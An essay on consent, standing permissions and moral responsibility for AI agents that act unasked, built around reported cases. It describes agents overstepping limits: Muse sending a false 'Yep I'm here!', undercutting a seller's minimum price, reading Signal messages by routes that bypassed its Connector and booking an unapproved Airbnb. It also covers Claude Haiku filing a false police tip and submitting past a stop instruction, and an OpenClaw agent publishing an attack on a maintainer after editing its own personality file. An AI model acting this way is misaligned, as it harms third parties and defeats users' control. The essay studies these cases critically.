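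When a user gives a standing permission, they agree to a description, and the assistant later decides which actions fit it. The description might name a tool (sending email), a group of recipients (colleagues only), a limit (nothing over £50) or a result (no new commitments). The choice of description matters because an acceptance sent to Tom may be a trivial email but a serious commitment.

Doctors presume consent when they treat an unconscious patient because they can't ask, whereas the assistant usually can. Presuming consent makes more sense if a pipe bursts in Nadia's flat while she is on a plane and the assistant calls a plumber. Horvitz's rule doesn't consider consent separately, only how likely she is to want something and how much she values each outcome. A standing permission could add consent by letting Nadia decide where the assistant may act on its predictions and where it has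 to ask.

### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings, including one for a Logitech keyboard priced at 15 Canadian dollars. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs the failed pickup from Robb's screenshots. A buyer called Usman agreed to collect the keyboard between eight and ten and reached Robb's building at about 9:15, but nobody came down. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb knew nothing about the visit. Usman left at 9:38 and gave him a negative rating.

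Muse sent Usman an apology in Robb's name and only then told Robb, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*. Robb at first said he had approved neither the deal nor the release of his address. After going through the logs with Meta's staff, he added that Muse had asked whether it could message Marketplace buyers once or always, and he had chosen "always". Muse then used a template that contained the pickup address he had typed in himself. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* quotes him as saying that the message went to "everyone that gave me an offer".

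Robb told the Associated Press that he thought Muse would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer (*He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). SMARTmania reports that Meta said its review had found no breach of the privacy rules he had set. Robb said the company promised to explain the permission more clearly.

Meta and Robb could both be right. The permission was for a tool, sending messages, but Robb was thinking about the result, selling a keyboard on terms he accepted. On Marketplace, one message can answer a question, give away an address and close a deal. When Meta announced Muse's British release, it promised that each yes would cover only what the user had approved, but Meta and the user can still disagree about what that was.

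Robb also complained about the sale of a different item. He had set a minimum price, and Muse apparently suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less. Meta acknowledged this error to the Associated Press without further comment. Permission to send messages can't plausibly include permission to contradict the seller's instructions.

### Signal messages and a holiday booking

Reuters published an investigation of Muse on 18 November, which ran in The Star as *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) and in The Straits Times as *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. It drew on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by the agent. Muse had reminded one employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she had definitely not given Muse access to other apps.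 A colleague replied that Muse's default setup on Android phones included permission to access push notifications, which can contain the text of incoming messages.

Reuters then tried to reproduce this with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. On an Android phone, Muse retrieved Signal messages from the notifications. On an Apple laptop, it read them by combining screenshots with accessibility tools, which help people with disabilities use their computers. In both cases it bypassed the "Connector" tool through which users are supposed to link their apps. The same requests failed on an iPhone. The testers had asked Muse to read the messages, so their results confirm that it could reach them but don't show how often it does so unasked. The evidence that it reads messages unasked comes from the employees' posts.

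Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Muse can access other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Google made a similar point about Android notifications. Apple restricted developers' use of its accessibility tools that week and introduced new permissions for agents.

Suppose the employee did tap "allow" on a notification screen while setting Muse up. With ordinary software, she could guess what would follow. A smartwatch app needs notifications to copy them to her wrist, and it will keep doing that. An agent can use the same access for anything the model works out how to do with it. Permission screens were designed for machines like those Fitts and his co-authors described in 1951, which do only what their designers planned.

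Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that using an agent is like handing someone your keys and a to-do list. Robb had given Muse both access and instructions, and the dispute was over how to interpret the instructions, whereas the Meta employee had given at most access.

Another employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta had said at launch that Muse would check before making a purchase. If the report is accurate, Meta's point about explicitly granted permissions doesn't apply, because the employee had given no permission to book. If the employee had asked for help with a trip and Muse took that as an instruction to book, the dispute would instead be about what the request covered.

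### Whether the user owns what follows

Someone might defend Meta in the keyboard case like this:

1. Anyone who freely permits a class of acts has to answer for the acts in that class.
2. Robb freely permitted Muse to send messages to buyers.
3. The messages that brought Usman to his building belonged to that class.
4. So Robb has to answer for them.

A good reason to accept the first premise is that delegation would hardly work if people could keep the results they liked and disown the rest. Robb chose "always" to avoid some bargaining, and if Muse had sold the keyboard at a good price, he would have kept the money. Meta's terms of service similarly hold users responsible for the agent's actions.

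The premise that permission given in advance covers a system's later acts is convincing only if the user understood the scope of the permission, could foresee the kind of act that followed, and had a real chance to withdraw.

Robb reviews technology for a living and still misunderstood the scope, so less experienced users will probably make the same mistake. Jason Aten, a columnist at Inc. magazine, had a similar argument with Meta after Muse read text messages from his Mac. Aten was sure he had refused access, and the Meta executive David Singleton replied that syncing messages is opt-in. Engadget reports that Aten answered that even if he had unknowingly clicked something, a system shouldn't be designed in a way that surprises people.

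People are often held to forms they didn't read, so a misunderstanding doesn't always excuse the user. But someone who signs a lease unread could have found out the rent by reading it. If the wording on Muse's permission screen was as unclear as Meta's promise to improve it suggests, Robb could have read it carefully and still not known whether "messages" included acceptances.

Robb had entered a pickup address for the sale, so he could have foreseen that buyers would receive it. He had much less reason to expect a message claiming that he was at home. Meta warns users that Muse can make mistakes or take unexpected actions, but a warning that broad would also cover the Airbnb booking and make the user responsible for anything the agent did.

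Robb could have revoked the permission at any moment, but that didn't help him because he didn't know there was a deal to stop until Usman had come and gone. Revoking it also couldn't undo the disclosure of his address to a stranger. Similarly, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press there was "no taking back" data that an agent had already read. According to Search Engine Journal, when OpenAI launched dots, disconnecting an app stopped new access but left whatever the dot had already saved from it, and users could clear those memories only by resetting the dot.

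So the argument works for part of the case. Robb should take responsibility for the fact that people who made him an offer learned where to collect the goods, though Meta shares that responsibility if its wording misled him. He shouldn't have to take responsibility for the message "Yep I'm here!", because he didn't write it and couldn't have expected it. The argument is even weaker for the Signal reminder, because the employee didn't remember granting the permission and could hardly have guessed how Muse would use it.

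### When people stop reading the question

The obvious remedy is to ask about everything, but people who are asked too often stop deciding carefully. Darinor's *"Ask the User to Approve" Is Not a Security Control* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes a prompt that a user considers carefully on Monday but answers by reflex by Wednesday, because they have to make the same judgement fifty times a day. People call this *approval fatigue*.

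AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) puts the decline within the first hour, but neither it nor Darinor offers measurements. The closest evidence is the high rate at which hospital clinicians override drug alerts. Some of those overrides are sensible, but a clinician overriding a warning, like a user approving a prompt, is pressing the button that lets them continue working.

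When Nadia approves a message without reading it, her approval works like a standing permission, but it looks worse for her afterwards. If she taps "yes" fifty times a day, the log will record that she approved the acceptance to Tom, whereas ticking "always allow" would have made it clear that she hadn't examined it.

AI Guild Blue recommends sorting acts by what is at stake and whether anyone can reverse them:

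| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Act, and offer an undo | Act, and list it in a digest to read later |
| Irreversible | Follow a fixed rule, with no prompt | Ask a person |

Sorting acts by how serious their consequences are helps Nadia catch the worst mistakes, but it may not help her catch more of them. Suppose the assistant asks her to approve 50 acts a day, one of which is a mistake, and she reads one prompt in five. She has a one-in-five chance of catching the mistake. If the assistant asks only about the ten acts with the most serious consequences, and she reads all ten prompts, she will catch any mistake among them. But if the mistake is equally likely to be any of the 50 acts, her chance of catching it is still one in five.

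Those acts are hard to recognise. The message about the 15-dollar keyboard was serious because of Robb's home address, but a system that sorted by price would have treated it as low stakes and never asked him. Accepting Tom's invitation would probably look trivial too, since nothing in Nadia's calendar shows that a child is waiting at a school gate.

### What the providers allow

According to Meta's British announcement, users must approve every purchase. This is Meta's firmest rule, and it is practical because software can recognise a payment fairly reliably. It wouldn't have helped Robb, because he was selling, not buying. For other tasks, users can choose whether Muse may proceed without asking and how long that permission lasts.

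A separate program called Sentinel checks Muse's actions and outgoing information against the permissions its user has granted. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, says the agent can't override Sentinel but concedes that Muse will still make mistakes. A check like this can stop an agent from exceeding its permissions, but it can't detect that a user misunderstood them, so Robb's "always allow" would presumably have passed.

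OpenAI's strictest limit is on the research a dot does before anyone asks, which is read-only. Users can write custom rules that give a dot more or less freedom in general, but Search Engine Journal reports that neither those rules nor the dot itself can lift this restriction. If a dot came across Tom's email during this research, it could make a note about Thursday but couldn't use its research tools to reply to him.

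That protects against unrequested acts better than against unrequested reading. In the Signal case, the Meta employee objected to Muse reading a private message at all, which a read-only agent can also do.

Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* suggests that users add their own rules for the rest of a dot's work. A $100 budget for a coffee maker should limit spending, not give permission to buy one, and approving one message shouldn't authorise later ones. Most people would assume both without saying so, which is a good reason to make them defaults.

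OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, covers going beyond a request in more general terms. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review on the blog thezvi, quotes a passage from the October 2026 version that is relevant to presumed consent. According to that passage, the model may point out that a user could regret an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

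The Spec's examples apply this to small matters too. In one, a user asks for a chicken pad Thai, and an old order confirmation in the model's context mentions a severe peanut allergy. The model should ask whether to add a note about the allergy. Ignoring the allergy is wrong, and so is adding the note without asking, even though the user would almost certainly want it. The blog calls the example odd, since someone with that allergy would hardly order pad Thai, but agrees with the broader point.

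Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a French summary, describes a model about to book a business trip to London. The model first proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours, and may not cross them later, even if that would serve the user. A model with authority to pay a supplier's recurring bills under $5,000 must still stop over certain problems with the bank details. The permission covers the routine payments the user had in mind, so an invoice under the limit can still fall outside it. On the same reading, Robb's permission would have covered answering questions about a keyboard but not claiming that he was at home.

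The October version also made controlling side effects a "user-level" principle, as Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports. Users can explicitly override principles at this level. The blog review calls the change regrettable because the principle used to be at the top level, which users can't override. But a user who wants a side effect should be able to authorise it, as long as the authorisation is explicit and not inferred by the model.

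In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them to hold uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour. Standing permission falls between the two. If in March Nadia allowed the system to reply to invitations, and in June Tom invites her to a meeting, she has permitted the system to accept but hasn't instructed it to. The higher standard seems right here, because she didn't know about Tom's meeting when she gave permission.

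The Spec and the constitution describe how a model should judge, whereas the read-only limit removes the tools it would need to misbehave. OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A limit on tools doesn't depend on the model's judgement, but it applies equally to acceptances Nadia would welcome and ones she wouldn't.

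### What previews, undo, expiry and records add

A preview lets the user see a particular act before it happens. Meta says Muse shows users exactly what it is about to do before it sends an email or buys something. The preview has to include the details that matter. Robb would have learned little from "Reply to Usman?", but he would have seen his own address in the full message. Previews could also help with standing permissions. If the "always allow" screen had displayed a typical message with his address filled in, Robb would have seen what he was agreeing to send.

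A user's lack of consent matters less if they can undo the act and notice it in time, although the ability to undo it doesn't add to their consent. A provider can give the user time to notice by holding a message for, say, ten minutes before sending it. This would help Nadia if she glanced at her phone between tasks, but not if she left it in the car.

An expiry date helps with permissions that people have forgotten. The notification access in the Signal case dated from Muse's initial setup, and a prompt to renew it a month later would have reminded the employee that it existed. Expiry wouldn't have helped Robb, whose sale went wrong within a day. Short expiry dates also make approval fatigue worse because they create more prompts.

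Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* proposes a stricter arrangement for workplaces. An employee called Emily asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. The assistant shows her exactly what it will submit, and her confirmation authorises one submission, which lapses if the assistant doesn't use it. When the risk is high, the confirmation should require something the assistant can't produce, such as a fingerprint, because the assistant could click an approve button itself. This suits access to company data, where mistakes are serious and requests fairly rare. It suits Nadia's invitations less well, because giving a fingerprint for each one could take her as much effort as answering it.

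A record of what an agent has done can't inform the user's consent to those actions, but it can inform the user's next decision. Robb learned what he had permitted by going through the logs with Meta. Muse's record also lists what the agent plans to do next, so in principle a user could spot a pickup before it happened, but people delegate tasks so that they don't have to keep watching them.

The record shouldn't come from the model's own account of events. When Aten asked Muse how it had obtained his messages, it replied that it was syncing notifications from his device. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* reports that Singleton called this explanation inaccurate and said the permission steps held even if the app had a bug. Yet Meta's British announcement advises users to ask Muse what it has access to. If Singleton was right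 about Aten's case, Muse's answer can be wrong, and users need a log kept by the software that enforces the permissions.

### People who agreed to nothing

Usman drove half an hour to Robb's building, as TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'* reports. He brought his wife and daughter, according to *Той пое контрола над профила ми*, a Bulgarian summary of a Guardian article. None of the three had given permission in advance, and Usman thought he was talking to Robb.

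Robb suggested labeling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". A label wouldn't amount to Usman's consent, but it would have given him a reason to doubt that anyone was at home. It would also help Tom, who might ask Nadia to confirm before turning down another appointment if he knew that software had accepted on her behalf.

Labels don't help people whose messages an agent reads. Rivera points out that an agent with access to an inbox also reads what friends and family have sent, whether or not they agreed to that. The Meta employee's sister had written on a service that people choose because outsiders can't read their messages, but an agent run by Meta, which owns the rival service WhatsApp, read hers. This makes her case different from showing a letter to a secretary, which people have always been free to do.

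Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants developers to be able to mark their apps as off-limits to agents, and operating systems to enforce the mark. This would have protected the sister without anyone having to ask her. It would also stop people with a good reason, such as poor eyesight, from using an agent on their own messages.

Meta says that when it processes information from external sources about people who don't use Muse, it doesn't link that information to any Meta account or store it in a form that would reasonably let the company identify them. This limits what Meta can learn about the sister, but it doesn't restrict what Muse does with her message.

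The Model Spec includes an example about the use of personal information. A user whose friend Leo has recently stopped drinking asks for a birthday invitation. The model should propose ramen and mini-golf without giving the reason. Leo never agreed to let ChatGPT know about his drinking, but at least the other guests won't learn of it from the invitation.

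## Who is morally responsible when the system moves first

Nadia never agreed to meet Tom on Thursday, and if her standing permission didn't cover accepting the meeting, she can fairly tell him so. But Tom still sat alone in a meeting room, and he may want to know whose fault that was. Since the early 2000s, philosophers have argued over whether harm done by a machine can be nobody's fault.

### When someone is to blame

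Most philosophers accept two conditions for blame, both of which go back to Aristotle. The *control condition* requires that the person could have made things turn out differently. A driver whose well-maintained brakes fail without warning doesn't meet it. The *knowledge condition* requires that the person knew what they were doing, or should have known, which rules out blaming a host who serves walnuts to a guest whose allergy nobody had mentioned.

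People can meet these conditions before the harm happens. A drunk driver has little control when the car leaves the road but had plenty before the first drink, so we trace the blame back to the decision to drink. Someone who didn't know a gun was loaded because they never checked is to blame for not checking.

A person can meet the knowledge condition without foreseeing the exact harm. The owner of a dog that snaps at strangers knows that it may well bite someone, even without knowing whom or when. Much of the disagreement about machines is over whether knowing only that a system may do something wrong is enough to make a person blameworthy for whatever it then does.

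### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), was concerned with machines that keep learning after their makers have released them. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Their arguments differ in detail but share this structure:

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
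2. The people who build a learning machine can't control or foresee everything it will do.
3. Nor can the people who use it.
4. The machine itself is not a fit target for blame.
5. So when such a machine does harm that neither its makers nor its users could control or foresee, nobody is to blame.

Matthias supported the second premise by contrasting learning machines with ordinary programs. A programmer who writes every rule can check every rule, so a faulty rule is the programmer's mistake. A learning machine's behavior also depends on what it encounters after its release. Sparrow compared blaming its programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The third premise rests on the same unpredictability, since an officer who deploys a weapon that picks its own targets hasn't picked them. Sparrow defended the fourth premise by arguing that nobody can punish a machine,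 because nothing we do to it would make it suffer.

Matthias, as quoted by Calderonio, described cases in which "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. He thought society would have to either stop using such machines, though he considered giving them up unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility would sometimes fail. Sparrow concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unethical because someone must be answerable for deaths in war.

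The conclusion follows from the premises, so critics have to reject a premise or show that the conclusion is harmless.

### What initiative adds

Sparrow's officer ordered a mission, and so at least decided that there would be an attack and roughly where and when. Nadia made no such decision about Tom. She gave no instruction that she could have worded more carefully, and a careful person in her position would have had no occasion to think about Thursday. If the assistant works silently, she also can't correct the mistake, because she doesn't know about it.

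Initiative therefore strengthens the third premise, about users, more than it strengthens the second. When a system acts unasked, some of the control that the user would have had moves to whoever designed it. The provider of Nadia's assistant decided that it should look for proposals in her email, how sure it must be before it acts, and whether it tells her afterwards, whereas the maker of a word processor doesn't choose what its customers write.

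Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, warn that AI agents might open responsibility gaps, and describe two ways of deciding how much risk an agent should take. In their example, Nate and Kate both prefer a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations to a mediocre one that does, and both think they have an even chance of getting a table at the fashionable one. Nate takes the chance, and Kate books the mediocre one. A "proxy" agent would copy each person's attitude to risk, while an "off-the-shelf tool" would follow an attitude that its developer had set or tightly limited. If Kate's agent gambles on the fashionable restaurant and she goes hungry, she has a stronger complaint against the developer if the agent is a tool, because the developer chose the gamble. If it is a proxy, her complaint depends on whether it copied her attitude correctly.

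### Tracing blame to whoever built it or switched it on

The drunk driver case suggests that one can answer Matthias and Sparrow by looking for an earlier decision. For Calderonio, that decision is pressing the start button. An officer chooses whether to activate an autonomous weapon and can foresee that it may make errors when acting by itself. Calderonio argues that the officer therefore had control and can be blamed, because pressing the button was the last human decision that contributed to the harm.

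Calderonio also argues that people can't hand their responsibility to a machine as they can to a colleague. If Nadia asks a secretary to manage her diary and the secretary agrees, the secretary becomes answerable for it, partly because the secretary could have refused. A program can neither accept nor refuse the job, so no responsibility passes to it.

A machine's autonomy doesn't by itself clear everyone of blame. People who foresee a risk are responsible for taking it, but whether they deserve blame depends on how large the risk was, why they took it and what precautions they took. A careful driver knows that accidents happen, but isn't to blame for hitting a child who runs out between parked cars. Similarly, if Nadia uses an assistant that makes bookings without being asked, she knows it will sometimes get one wrong. If those mistakes do her and her clients little harm and the assistant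 saves her a lot of work, she did nothing wrong by switching it on.

It can also be unclear who started the system. When OpenAI switched dots on by default for large companies, it made that decision for every firm that never changed the setting. And Nadia may have started her own assistant months ago. It makes more sense to trace the blame to the decision that created this particular risk, such as letting the assistant write to clients without asking, or keeping it running after it had already double-booked her. Different people may have made those decisions.

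Sparrow's comparison of programmers to parents whose children have left their care is weaker than it was in 2007. Calderonio thinks that machines never leave their users' care, but that the comparison probably still holds for programmers. It doesn't hold for many current agents, because a company that runs an agent on its own servers, updates it and can switch it off is more like a parent whose child still lives at home.

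### Sharing responsibility among the people in charge

Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that a self-driving car decides when to brake, but as the junior partner in a collaboration that people lead. They set its goals, supervise it, and can stop it or change how it works. To find out who is responsible for a crash, Nyholm would ask who could start and stop the car, who was monitoring it, and who could update it. Depending on the car, that might be the owner or the manufacturer.

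Nadia can disconnect her assistant, while the provider can see how often it double-books people and can change it for everyone. The provider therefore bears more responsibility when thousands of users suffer the same mistake, and Nadia bears more when the mistake depends on something only she knew.

But the partnership is harder to recognise when the system acts unasked. A person chooses where each of Nyholm's cars goes, but nobody set the goal of seeing Tom on Thursday. Sharing responsibility can also leave each person with very little of it. If the designer, the tester, Nadia's firm and Nadia each made a small and reasonable decision, perhaps none of them did anything bad enough to deserve blame, and the responsibility gap remains.

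### Four gaps instead of one

Tom may not be looking for someone to blame. He may just want to know what happened, or to be sure it won't happen again. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate has run several such concerns together. The examples and remedies here apply their four gaps to Nadia:

| Gap | What is missing | In Nadia's case | What would help |
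|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved acted reasonably | Clear duties for designers and users, set in advance |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the act to those it affected | She can't tell Tom why "she" accepted | A log with reasons she can read |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | It would arise if she worked for the city planning office | Outside review of the office's system |
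| Active responsibility | People who treat preventing the harm as their job | The designers expect her to check, and she expects them to have checked | Giving someone that job |

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that a single fix, such as a new law or more transparent software, could close all four responsibility gaps. They want designers to consider the whole arrangement of people and machines. The system should respond to the reasons that matter to the people concerned, and at least one person should understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for it.

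This reply fits unrequested acts especially well, because they almost always create the second gap, even when they don't create the first. Someone who made a request can at least explain what they were trying to achieve, but Nadia made no request, so she has to find out what her assistant did before she can explain anything to Tom.

### Whether a gap would matter

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He points out that holding someone responsible includes several practices, such as judging what an act shows about a person, asking for their reasons and demanding that they make amends. Where one of these doesn't fit, another usually will. People can direct some of them at a machine, by correcting or restricting it. Tom does have these options, but Matthias and Sparrow claimed that nobody *deserves blame* for certain harms, and being able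 to retrain a model doesn't show that anyone does.

Peter Königs argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that believers in responsibility gaps haven't made clear when they occur or why they would be bad. After all, people already live with harms that are nobody's fault, such as the accident with the careful driver. Königs is not convinced by the fear that gaps would have harmful consequences, or by Sparrow's worry about war.

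The fear of what happens when nobody can be blamed deserves more weight when systems take the initiative. If a company could escape blame by letting its software act without asking, it would have a reason to build software that didn't ask. That incentive doesn't make an unforeseeable harm anyone's fault, but it is a reason to give someone a duty to deal with the harm, as compensation laws sometimes do.

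People also take on such duties even when no law requires it. In his essay *Moral Luck*, Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver's friends would tell him that he wasn't to blame, but they would think something was wrong with him if he felt no worse than a bystander. Trystan Goetze applies a related idea to computing in *Mind the Gap* (2022), arguing that professionals are so closely involved with the systems they build that they should take responsibility for the harm those systems cause, even when they weren't at fault.

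Nadia would probably do this without needing a philosophical argument for it. She would phone Tom, apologise and offer to come to his office next time, and neither of them would have to think she had done anything wrong. Tom would have an explanation and some amends, which may be all he wanted. The weakness is that someone has to volunteer to take responsibility, and Tom can reach Nadia much more easily than he can reach the provider. If users always apologise, the provider may never learn that its software keeps double-booking people.

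### When blame lands on the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named a harsher version of this problem. In a *moral crumple zone*, a person who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". But the plant's managers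 had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and the designers had left out the indicator the operators needed. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation.

A user whom the system never consulted fits this description in some ways. Tom will blame Nadia first because the acceptance came in her name, although she had almost no control over it. In the keyboard sale, Usman gave Robb a negative rating for a message Robb hadn't seen. Such users have a better excuse than the operators, who turned the pumps off themselves.

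However, the operators were employees using equipment that others had chosen, whereas Nadia chose her assistant, benefits from it and can disconnect it. If her firm had made her use it, her position would be much closer to theirs. If it had double-booked her five times and she had left the settings alone, Tom would have a fair complaint against her. So a user who wasn't consulted is in a moral crumple zone when people blame her for the act itself, but not when they blame her for a decision she made.

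Asking for her approval doesn't necessarily get her out of it, since she may be tapping "yes" by reflex.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a website where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved murders. Anthropic was having the model make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

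The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the tip, whose supposed author recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page and asked the police to get in touch. But the page didn't describe a suspect, and the model had left the contact fields blank, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

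Nobody had asked the model for a tip. It had only a general instruction to invent something to do, which left it about as much initiative as a system can have while still working on an assignment. This is still a poor example of a responsibility gap, because Anthropic had control and a fair amount of foresight. It built the model, ran the test and connected the model to live websites, so no separate user shared the responsibility. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. Whoever wrote that list had thought about what the model might do on other people's websites. They could hardly have predicted an invented memory about a murder, but they could have predicted a made-up entry on a form that some public office would take seriously, and failing to guard against that was ordinary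 carelessness.

Search Engine Journal reports Anthropic's view that the model seemed to be producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone. That may help explain what was wrong with the model, but it doesn't excuse the company, because the police would have received the same false statement either way.

In a separate evaluation, Anthropic had told the same model to stop before the final submission. The model submitted anyway, several times, because it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic is less to blame for this than for the tip, because it had foreseen the danger and tried to prevent it. But a written instruction was a weak precaution. Anthropic later took a stronger one by cutting off the live internet for all its internal evaluations.

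Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as minimal. The tip did little harm partly by luck, because it landed in a spam folder. Even if it hadn't, it might only have wasted staff time, since a police spokesman told PhillyVoice that staff review every tip before passing it on (*Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case*, 2026). But the company would have been just as careless if the tip had led detectives to pursue an innocent person.

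The police also objected to the delay. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The model's unpredictability can't excuse the delay, because Anthropic didn't have to predict the model's actions to check them afterwards. In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, the failure looks like a lack of active responsibility.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

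Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small improvement to the library's code. Shambaugh turned it down, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him for prejudice (Willison, 2026). Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside for beginners.

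The account belonged to "MJ Rathbun", an agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people run AI agents on their own machines. Its owner later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reprints their statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, manage its own schedule and blog often. When it passed on comments from other people, the owner usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The owner said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. They kept the agent running for six more days, and said they had told it only to "act more professional" after the attack.

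A file called SOUL.md, which set out the agent's personality, called it a "scientific programming God" and told it not to stand down if it was right. OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it, and the owner didn't know when the line about standing down had been added or changed. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75 per cent, that the owner ordered or approved the post at 20 per cent, and that a person was posing as an AI at 5 per cent. Part of his evidence that the agent acted without direction is that it published the post 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous activity.

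Ordering an attack is worse than failing to prevent one, so blame depends heavily on which of these happened. Shambaugh thinks it makes little difference, because either way one person can now harass many others without anyone tracing it. That may be right for protecting the next victim.

Suppose the owner's statement is true. They couldn't have foreseen this particular post, and by Shambaugh's estimate agents capable of it had existed for only about two weeks. But they had set an agent to write publicly about its work, which involved dealing with strangers, and had told it not to ask before responding to them. An unfair post about somebody was foreseeable. The owner had also switched between models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The answer to Nyholm's question about who was monitoring the system is therefore clearly the owner,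 who had more reason to monitor it because they had made it hard for anyone else to.

The case for a responsibility gap is stronger if the agent itself wrote the combative lines in the file, because then no person chose its character. Even so, the owner let the agent rewrite its own character with almost no supervision, and OpenClaw's developers supplied a file that encouraged this. The post would still result from human decisions, but much vaguer ones that deserve less blame. There is no such excuse for leaving the agent running after it had reported the angry reactions.

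A boss who says "don't do that again" after the event bears more responsibility than one who urged restraint beforehand, because the first gave no guidance until something went wrong. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent's account argued the opposite in defence of the owner. The account also asked what an owner could do to an agent beyond adding a note to its instructions, but the owner could have turned the agent off.

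Elish's idea applies here in reverse, because a machine with a human name was taking blame that belonged to a person. The owner wrote "I do not know why MJ Rathbun decided" to publish the attack, as if the agent were a colleague who had misbehaved.

Shambaugh also had no one to hold accountable for the attack. The agent's owner offered an apology that Shambaugh considered half-hearted, but he could hardly ask for more because the owner stayed anonymous. By contrast, when the technology news site Ars Technica covered the story days later and printed quotations from Shambaugh that an AI had made up, its reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh saw this as a sign that the system of accountability worked, because readers knew whom to be angry with.

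### Where the positions disagree

| Position | The false tip | The attack on Shambaugh, if nobody ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody is to blame for a tip that nobody could foresee | Nobody is to blame, especially if the agent rewrote its own file |
| Start button | Anthropic, because it started the test | The owner, whoever wrote the file |
| Careless earlier decision | Anthropic, for leaving forms out of its instructions | The owner, but less so if the agent rewrote the file |
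| Human-led partnership | Anthropic, in every role | Mostly the owner, with a share for OpenClaw's developers |
| Four gaps | The main failure was that nobody checked for 72 days | The main failure was that nobody could find the owner |
| No gap that matters | Correct the model and the test | Shut the agent down, and don't assume that someone must be to blame |

Most of the replies trace responsibility to Anthropic in the first case. They differ more in the second, particularly if the agent changed its own personality. The start-button argument seems too harsh because it makes the owner as responsible as if they had written every line, while the gap argument seems too lenient because it clears the owner entirely. Looking for a careless earlier decision gives a more believable answer, because blame can then vary with what the owner could have expected. This approach also explains why Anthropic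 is less to blame when it had told the model to stop.

### Does whoever acts first answer for it?

Acting first does not settle who is morally responsible for the result. The first to act is often the system, which has nothing of its own to make amends with. If only people count, the answer depends on where the account begins. Tom acted first by proposing a meeting. Someone who sided with MJ Rathbun, as about a quarter of the commenters Shambaugh came across did, could say that Shambaugh started it by rejecting the code. The agent's owner acted before either of them by switching it on, and OpenClaw's developers acted before the owner.

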